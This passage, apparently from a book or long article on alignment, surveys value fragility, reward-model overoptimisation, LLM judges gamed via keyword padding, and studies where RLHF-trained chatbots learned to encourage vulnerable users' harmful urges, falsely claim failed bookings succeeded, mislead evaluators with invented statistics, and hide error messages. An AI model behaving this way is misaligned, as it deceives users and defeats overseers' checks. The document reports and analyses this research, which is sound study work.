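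Counting only named individuals has a much stronger effect. If the AI cares only about 1,000 particular people, every stand-in scores zero and the AI spends the whole million on those people. Hibbard's fixed list of people and kindness as Christiano describes it both work this way.

The example assumes that people and stand-ins are substitutes, so that enough stand-ins can make up for any number of people. Diminishing returns don't remove the problem if they apply to the combined score, because an AI that values the logarithm of that score still does best by supporting only stand-ins. But if it values the logarithm of the number of people plus the logarithm of the number of stand-ins, it has to support some of each. With equal weights, it spends 500,000 units on each group and keeps 500 people. The example also assumes that scores add up without limit and that no law, rule or bargain stops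 the AI from neglecting people.

### A concern that is easily satisfied

Suppose the AI's score for this concern is capped at 1,000. Reaching the cap would take 1,000 real people, but the AI can also reach it with 3,334 stand-ins, which use only 3,334 units. It then has no reason to spend any of the remaining 996,666 units on this concern. If it has no other use for them, people might keep them and live on them. The AI would be leaving people alone because it wanted nothing more, so they would be at risk if it later found another use for the units.

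Easily satisfied preferences are attractive for a different reason. An AI whose needs are easily met has less to gain from a fight. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers find out which of an AI's unintended preferences are easy to meet, and meet them as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. If an AI wants a high score after each task, developers can give it one, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. The proposal compares such a preference to hunger, which is compatible with being a decent person, even though most people would steal before they starved.

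The developers would learn what the system wants by offering it choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The proposal's author tried a simple version on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having such preferences. Satisfying only some of what a system wants is also risky. If 90% of its motivation is to score well and the rest is to gain power over the long term, giving it high scores may leave it free to concentrate on power. The author thinks AI systems far more powerful than humanity are still likely to take control unless they are mostly aligned.

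Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a related case for training AI systems to have diminishing returns from resources. Such a system would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. If it were misaligned, it would often prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion, so people could pay it not to rebel.

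Both proposals are mainly about keeping an AI from fighting people. They do less to determine what will satisfy an AI's preference about people. In the example, a company that offered the AI 3,334 simulated people would fully satisfy its preference, and very cheaply. If the AI instead wanted 1,000 named people to be well, satisfying it would mean looking after those people.

### How close to right is close enough

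Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is "fragile", meaning that a powerful optimiser whose goals lacked just one part of what people value, such as their dislike of boredom, could produce a future worth almost nothing. Cross and colleagues formalised a version of this claim. In their model, people give every state of the world a value between 0 and 1. Developers train an AI until its values pass some test of similarity to people's, and then let it optimise the world. As the AI's power grows without limit, probability concentrates on the states it rates highest. Cross and colleagues call the AI's values catastrophic if this drives expected human value to its minimum, whatever the starting point and method of optimising.

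Suppose the world has finitely many states, the test limits the share of states about which the AI may disagree with people, and people consider no state perfect. Then one disagreement is enough for catastrophe. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that controls two railway switches. People rate letting both trains go straight on at 0.9, diverting only one train at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and diverting both, which causes a crash, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1, so it prefers the crash. With twenty switches there are 1,048,576 arrangements, so an AI with one disastrous error would pass a test that allowed one disagreement in a million.

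People are safer if they consider many states perfect, because the AI's values are then catastrophic only if they downgrade every one of those states as well as upgrade a terrible one. Otherwise, some methods of optimising might settle on a perfect state. If people gave a value of 1 to letting both trains go straight on, the AI would have to get two of the four values wrong to be catastrophic. But in a world that varies continuously, catastrophic values can pass any test of this kind that allows some error. The AI's values can have a spike so narrow that the test almost never samples it, though a powerful enough optimiser will find it.

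Cross and colleagues also study proxies that include every attribute, the case that Neth wanted to add. For example, an AI running a restaurant might give some weight to both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, but trade one for the other at the wrong rate. For any point on the frontier of what the restaurant can achieve, where more of one means less of the other, some proxy of this kind is maximized there. This includes the point with the most meals and no satisfaction at all. How wrong the rate must be to lead there depends on the shape of the values. In the shopping model, a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5 did very little harm.

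These theorems prove that catastrophic values can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. The researchers concede that training would not naturally produce the narrow spike. They hope for designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the top few per cent of options rather than always taking the best. The simulated shoppers with large errors would have benefited from a similar limit.

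A stricter kind of similarity, in which the AI's estimate of a state's value is never wrong by more than ε, does protect people. The state the AI rates highest is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the AI can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best state by at most ε. Serious harm therefore requires a large error somewhere, as in extremal Goodhart, but the limit is hard to guarantee for states that nobody has tested. Small errors about individual items can also add up to a large error about a world full of them. In the stand-in example, the AI gives 0.3 to something that may be worth nothing. If it is worth nothing, the error across a million stand-ins is 300,000.

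### Doubts about fragility

AI risk researcher Katja Grace doubts that small errors in an AI's values would ruin everything. She points out that the usual examples involve someone listing human values and forgetting one entirely, such as consciousness, which is like describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A modern learning system's picture of a face is imperfect, but it usually looks very much like a face. She suspects that values an AI learned from examples would be wrong in this milder way, and might lead to a wonderful world, though not the best one.

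One reply was that "close" depends on who is measuring. An AI may rate two descriptions of a good life as nearly identical when they seem completely different to the person who has to live it. Another participant proposed looking at the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like. Such experiments tend to produce noise and strange patterns rather than a perfect cat, which suggests that a system can recognise ordinary examples well but still choose the extreme one badly. Rohin Shah answered that image collections are too limited to teach human concepts, and that a system with richer experience would probably learn roughly what people mean by a tree. Another researcher doubted that this would extend to values.

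Grace's other objection is that the pessimistic argument assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values permanently. If people can go on correcting AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they can do so faster than the systems gain influence. Corporations and political processes already have aims that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure more or less restrain them. This is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy applied to a whole society, and it is weak in the same way if the AI moves too fast or interferes with the people correcting it.

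The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concedes more to the pessimists in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote in 2025 shortly before joining Anthropic. He accepts that if an AI cares about long-term outcomes, has values that aren't exactly right and optimises them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He argues that developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which he thinks can be safe even if its motivations are quite strange. Similarly, an image classifier only has to be reliable enough on the pictures it is given, even if it would disagree with people about other possible pictures.

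Carlsmith also disputes an argument in *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, and will therefore always want more resources. He doubts that an AI with strange preferences must have many of them. Even if one can never be fully satisfied, the AI may have stronger reasons against a takeover, such as a refusal to do certain things or a fear of failing. Such a preference would determine the AI's choice only if the AI would lose almost nothing by taking over. He allows that a system much more powerful than humanity might be in that position, but thinks developers can keep less advanced systems out of it, and that those systems could help with safety research.

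The refusals Carlsmith has in mind apply to actions rather than outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie doesn't tell one lie now to prevent five later. An AI that refused in this way to kill or replace people would not compare a person who takes 1,000 units with a stand-in that takes 1. But if it still wanted the highest score, it might look for something its rule didn't forbid, such as persuading people to have no children and filling the space with stand-ins. Carlsmith recognises this general problem. He also says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems with strange motives and greater than human intelligence to turn down chances of power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

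## A reward model in place of human raters

Cross and colleagues' theorems do not establish how often training produces catastrophic values. Reward models allow a more practical test, because developers already optimise against them and researchers can check the results with a second judge that was not used in training.

### From comparisons to a score

To turn raters' choices between pairs of replies into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which reply a beats reply b with probability

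1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)) / s)),

where r is a reply's score and s is the amount of noise in the choices. With s = 1, replies with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of one point wins about 73% of the time and a lead of three points about 95%. Training changes the scores most when they made the rater's choice look unlikely. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every reply would change nothing.

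Developers can then optimise the score by reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the system delivers the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. With reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty from the score as the model moves away from the original, because the reward model was trained on replies like the original's and may be unreliable on others.

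The penalty uses the KL divergence from the original model. This takes the replies the optimised system gives and averages the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each one has become. For best-of-n it is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 1,000 that is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9. With n = 60,000 it is about 10, so sixty times as many replies add only about 4.

### The gold-model experiment

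Asking people to judge replies at every stage of optimisation is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network). This model compared 100,000 pairs of replies and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

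The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score R, measured from the unoptimised model:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to 60,000.

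The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 replies to reach. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and fell more gently. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Optimising a larger language model barely moved the peak. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain,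 so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the results for one riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", are less orderly than the average curves.

| Replies to choose from | Winning reply | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
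| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

### The human in the experiment is also a model

The correct answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole answer slightly higher. The gold model stands in for human raters, and the experiment treats its scores as correct even when they are wrong. The falling curves therefore measure only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, not how far the gold model departs from people's ratings or how far those ratings depart from people's interests.

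Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those raters' choices would presumably give the trick a high score too, and a proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would show no over-optimisation.

Simulating the human could bias the results in either direction. People get tired and disagree, so real comparisons are noisier than the gold model's and probably produce worse proxies. But the proxies and the gold model had the same basic architecture, and any errors they shared would hide failures that a person would notice.

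There is some evidence from real raters. In an earlier OpenAI summarisation project, people liked the summaries better as training moved the model away from its starting point, and then liked them less as it went further. The over-optimised summaries were full of tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Anthropic tried another check, which Nathan Lambert describes in his RLHF course (Lambert, in *Lecture 9*). It split its human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against only one of the two. If the two reward models' scores diverge, the language model is exploiting quirks of the one it was trained against. An error common to most raters would be in both halves, so this check would miss it.

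Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised chatbot gets better scores even on new questions. Testing it on more varied questions would not expose the problem unless somebody judged the answers differently.

### Why the best score is usually too high

The optimiser's curse quantifies regressional Goodhart, in which choosing a high score also tends to mean choosing an error that inflates the score. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) give an example with three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased and has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it can expect to be disappointed by that amount. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out that with 30 equal options the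 expected disappointment is about 2. With 1,000, it is about 3.2.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one is often chosen for its higher value. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 and a 73% chance of choosing the best option. They first published a disappointment of 0.22 because of an error in their simulation.

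The curse can do damage when most of the options are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes to itself and keeps any that score above zero on a noisy test. Suppose every proposal makes the system worse by 1 point, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 1. About one proposal in six will pass. The test overstates the value of these accepted proposals by 1.53 points on average, so each is recorded as an average gain of about half a point when it actually makes the system 1 point worse.

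In best-of-n sampling, independent bell-curve errors alone would not make quality fall as n grows, just as they did not make the city's top-scoring district a bad choice. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall, so they concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or something other than noise contributed.

### Heavy and light tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Adults' heights have a light tail, since nobody is ten times the average height, but a few books sell ten thousand times as many copies as the average book. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how this difference affects the KL penalty. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the reward model's error.

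Kwa and colleagues proved that if U is heavy-tailed over the original model's replies, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some altered model achieves that reward within that divergence. It does so by very occasionally giving replies that are extremely overrated. If the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, for instance, the original model earns more than 1,000 on one reply in a billion. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Best-of-1,000 sampling produces more than 400 times as much. The altered model behaves like the original in the other 999 replies out of a thousand, so if V has a light tail, users get almost no benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though the name is strong for a model that merely fails to improve.

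The result is much better when the tails are light. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit. Unlike the heavy-tail theorem, this one requires independence, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate that assumption.

They also show that it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad replies without error, but its errors on replies within one point of average have a standard deviation of 2. About one reply in 800 then scores above 6 by luck, while only one in a billion is good enough to deserve such a score. Someone who accepts only replies scoring above 6 will get almost entirely middling ones, and raising the threshold won't help.

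Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot replies roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found little to exploit. Using the best sequence in 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They therefore suspect that Gao's gold scores fell because error and utility were dependent, and raising the proxy's score activated features that people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might still have had heavy tails. The heavy-tail theorem also proves only that a bad model exists near the original, and training may not find it.

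Some failures do appear at a small measured distance. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model was trained on legal questions, and its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 while its proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. That figure may be an average per token (roughly, per word), as is common in such logs, and if so the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 percentage points on a larger test, and its answers had more citations and legal jargon and were about 86 words longer.

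### Whether a reward model must be roughly right everywhere

Yudkowsky's claim that maximising what raters teach would be lethal led to a narrower dispute among readers of an online forum. One participant argued that a reward model can be slightly inaccurate but must be approximately right everywhere, because a strong optimiser will find any place where it is badly wrong. One of Thomas's co-authors replied that this is not quite true. If errors are independent of utility and both are light-tailed, strong optimisation will still produce high utility even when the errors are unbounded.

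Another participant objected to writing the reward as V + X because this suggests that the proxy contains true utility everywhere and that the error merely disturbs it. If the difference between any two unrelated functions is called "error", that error will probably be large where the first function is highest, so it depends heavily on what somebody is maximising. On this view, a reward model may match people's judgement on familiar replies but be almost unrelated to it elsewhere.

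The co-author accepted that independence was the weakest part of the argument, but he thought the sum naturally describes a reward model that misses some things people value or rewards some tricks. He also argued that the match on familiar replies is not a coincidence, because training picks up real features of the data. He hoped to replace independence with a requirement that errors average zero, but the example of the overrated middling replies rules out the simplest version of that replacement.

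A reward model that is roughly right everywhere is enough to limit the loss from optimising it, as the 2ε limit in Cross and colleagues' work shows. This isn't always necessary, but the known exceptions need assumptions that real raters probably break. One example from the discussion was asking people the most that anybody should spend to save one child from leukaemia. Most would say there is no limit. A hospital system that learned this answer faithfully could spend its whole budget on one patient, and its error is largest where the most money is at stake.

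Defenders of RLHF point out that training starts from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The penalty keeps the model close to that starting point, so they expect bizarre strategies such as threatening the raters to require a large change. Critics answer that a model with a good grasp of people needs only a small change to start exploiting predictable mistakes in their ratings. They add that experiments that use human ratings as the final test can't detect cases where the raters are wrong.

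### More data and newer reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and chose from up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts.

They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, replies have bell-curve qualities with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of all replies that suit a given prompt. The gain in true reward can't exceed

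σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Allowing more divergence (K) stops helping once K passes the logarithm of the amount of useful data, so doubling the data justifies raising K by only about 0.7. In the experiment, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak by about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

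The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. This is moderately good news, since developers who stop near the peak keep a real gain even with poor labels. But the experiment used no human labels, and it reweighted or selected existing replies instead of training a language model to produce new ones.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train a language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts replacing the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

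### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is correct. Unlike a reward model that outputs only a score, this kind of judge can explain its verdict and apply written instructions. But its verdicts still simulate human approval, and a more accurate judge isn't always better to train against.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the task was creative writing. On a fixed set of answers, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. But when the judges were used to train writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the models that the gold model rated higher in seven of eight matched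 settings. Some reasoning judges also produced better writing models partway through their own training than at the end, even though they were more accurate at the end. Larger judges produced substantially better writing models. A limited check with a different gold judge was inconclusive, so the ranking may partly depend on the choice of gold model.

A judge's accuracy can also be overstated from the start. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge on 15 directories of code until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 code repositories it matched them 51.9% of the time. An automatic optimiser then exploited the judge's bias towards certain keywords by rewriting its instructions so that every explanation began with a standard paragraph full of them. The paragraph raised the scores without breaking any rule or adding any information.

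In early runs of the same project, agents with file access also read answers left over from previous evaluations. Gao and colleagues had considered their 2022 models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

Developers can repair particular weaknesses once someone has noticed them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges, including leading commercial models of the time, often accepted answers that were nearly empty. Judges retrained to resist these answers did so very well and still performed well on ordinary tests. On AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with a language-model judge, a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 in 2024, but Lambert says it did not do so in real use. The leaderboard later added a correction for answer length.

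### Combining reward models and retraining them

An ensemble combines several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Cautious versions use the lowest score any member gives, or subtract points when members disagree. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), these versions can substantially reduce over-optimisation in experiments, particularly when labels are noisy.

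*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) cautions that ensembles do not eliminate the problem, because all the members may make the same errors on unfamiliar replies. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all of them, averaging five models cuts the total variance by 40%, but averaging a hundred cuts it by only about 50%. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either if every member overrates the same thing. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to give high scores to apologies, and every model in an ensemble trained on the same comparisons might well do the same.

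That project's remedy is to keep updating the reward model during training, using the language model's internal activity, which looked clearly different when the language model was over-optimising. A more common approach is to collect fresh human comparisons of the language model's latest replies and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of this from their curve. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, retraining adds βd log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, whether from one to two or from eight to sixteen.

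When *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* appeared in 2025, its authors knew of no systematic study of repeated retraining. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each further round helps less.

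## Chatbots trained on users' approval

New human comparisons can correct a reward model only if the people making them can tell which reply is better. Developers usually pay raters to compare replies, but they would also like to learn from customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks are free, and developers can use them to train a chatbot to keep customers happy and to adapt it to different people. But a customer may click thumbs-up because a reply is flattering, or because they haven't yet discovered that it is false.

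### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what language models learn from this kind of feedback. The researchers had other language models play the users and rate the replies, because repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might harm people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The chatbot in most experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. The researchers chose four kinds of conversation where they expected problems.

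| Conversation | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes an urge, for example to take drugs or steal, and likes replies that support it | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has returned an error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives better ratings later if it turns out to be enjoyable | Leave out the drawbacks |
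| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users for one or two exchanges. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which makes well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. KTO can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, so it doesn't need comparisons between replies. The updated chatbot went through another round.

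Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The chatbot's replies varied at random, and training reinforced the variants that got better ratings, so it learned to deceive without being shown how. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

### Targeting 2% of users

In the first version of the therapy conversations, every user rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth than be supported in a habit they know is bad for them. Williams and Carroll's team therefore divided the users into a vulnerable group and a larger group who rated sensibly. Claude wrote backgrounds implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions. The instructions for simulating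 the ratings also differed between the groups.

When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the groups apart when the researchers removed the statement that vulnerable users were gullible.

Training on approval can reward a chatbot for treating even a small group of users differently. Suppose 2% of conversations are with vulnerable users, who give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, and all other users give one only to sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets a thumbs-up 98% of the time, but one that recognizes the vulnerable users and encourages only them gets one every time. Someone who checks 100 random conversations with the second chatbot will find two bad ones on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none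 (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

Standard tests are even less likely to reveal the problem, because they may not include anyone who looks vulnerable. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), and many of the harmful chatbots scored about the same as before training. The therapy chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable was indistinguishable from the original on these tests.

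### Safety training and filters

The researchers first tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety data into every round. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage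 people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This is harder to catch because a sensible assistant might occasionally ask the same thing.

For the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. A filter is another proxy, and the chatbot had many rounds to find replies that passed the filter and pleased the user.

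Asking the chatbot to explain itself didn't help much either. When Williams and colleagues had a therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. They called this "motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do, and warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its reply.

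### What simulated users can show about real ones

The experiment shows that even fairly simple training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit users who reward harmful replies, if it can recognise them. It can't establish how many real people rate replies this way, because the researchers wrote the weakness into the simulated users' instructions. They also describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The simulated users lasted only one or two exchanges, whereas a real person who welcomes encouragement to drink may feel differently a few days later. Some of the chatbot's tactics may also exploit quirks of the models playing the users, rather than weaknesses real people share.

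Williams and colleagues answer that the result matters if even a small minority of real users resemble the vulnerable ones. This seems right, though a chatbot trained on real clicks would have to find that minority in much noisier data. The booking result needs a weaker assumption, mainly that people prefer good news. Anyone who can't see the error message, however independent or sceptical, will probably be pleased to hear that the ticket is booked.

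Real users also talk to chatbots for months. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, but this was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training on short conversations. They expect better training methods to make manipulation over longer conversations more effective, but their experiments neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

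In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with human participants to compare models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the question task, Wen's team hired 35 people with experience in reading and answering questions, and gave them the passage and a three-minute limit. For the programming task, 10 students had 10 minutes and could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

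The researchers trained the question-answering model using two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
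|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers became hardly any more correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

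Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending another. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented statistics or carefully selected quotations. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to spot.

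The students spent slightly longer on programs from the model after RLHF, about 558 seconds compared with 540, so laziness alone doesn't explain the higher error rates. Error rates also rose for most individual evaluators, not just a few gullible ones.

### A dispute over the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Carroll had also co-led the experiment with simulated users. The code cut the passages so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It also didn't give the reward models the passage. The question model could therefore rarely work out the right answer. Its reward could not depend on whether it had, but it could still get more reward by sounding convincing.

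The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that could handle long texts. They gave the full passage to both the question model and the reward model, and asked the question model to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so missing information may not fully explain the original result.

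The critics didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the incomplete information was deliberate, because human evaluation often works that way. The critics replied that the paper never mentions this, and that a developer would treat it as a bug.

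The original study is still good evidence that the later outputs misled its evaluators more often, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs when the model has the information it needs. Wen and colleagues' comparison also suggests the reward matters. When they trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and think this has already happened in products that train on users' ratings.

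### Rewarding what seems to have happened

A rater who sees only part of what a system did has to guess the rest, and her rating depends on the guess. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences mathematically. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value to the rater, and o the part she sees. If B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o, she values what she saw at

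Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where the sum covers everything that might have happened. If she then chooses between replies according to the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF learns these believed values instead of the true ones.

Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 and skipping the installation is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The rater sees a log that contains a success message, an error message or nothing. If the log is empty, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the installation, so she values an empty log at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5.

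| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.5 |
| Installs and shows errors | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2 | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1.5) = 4.25 |

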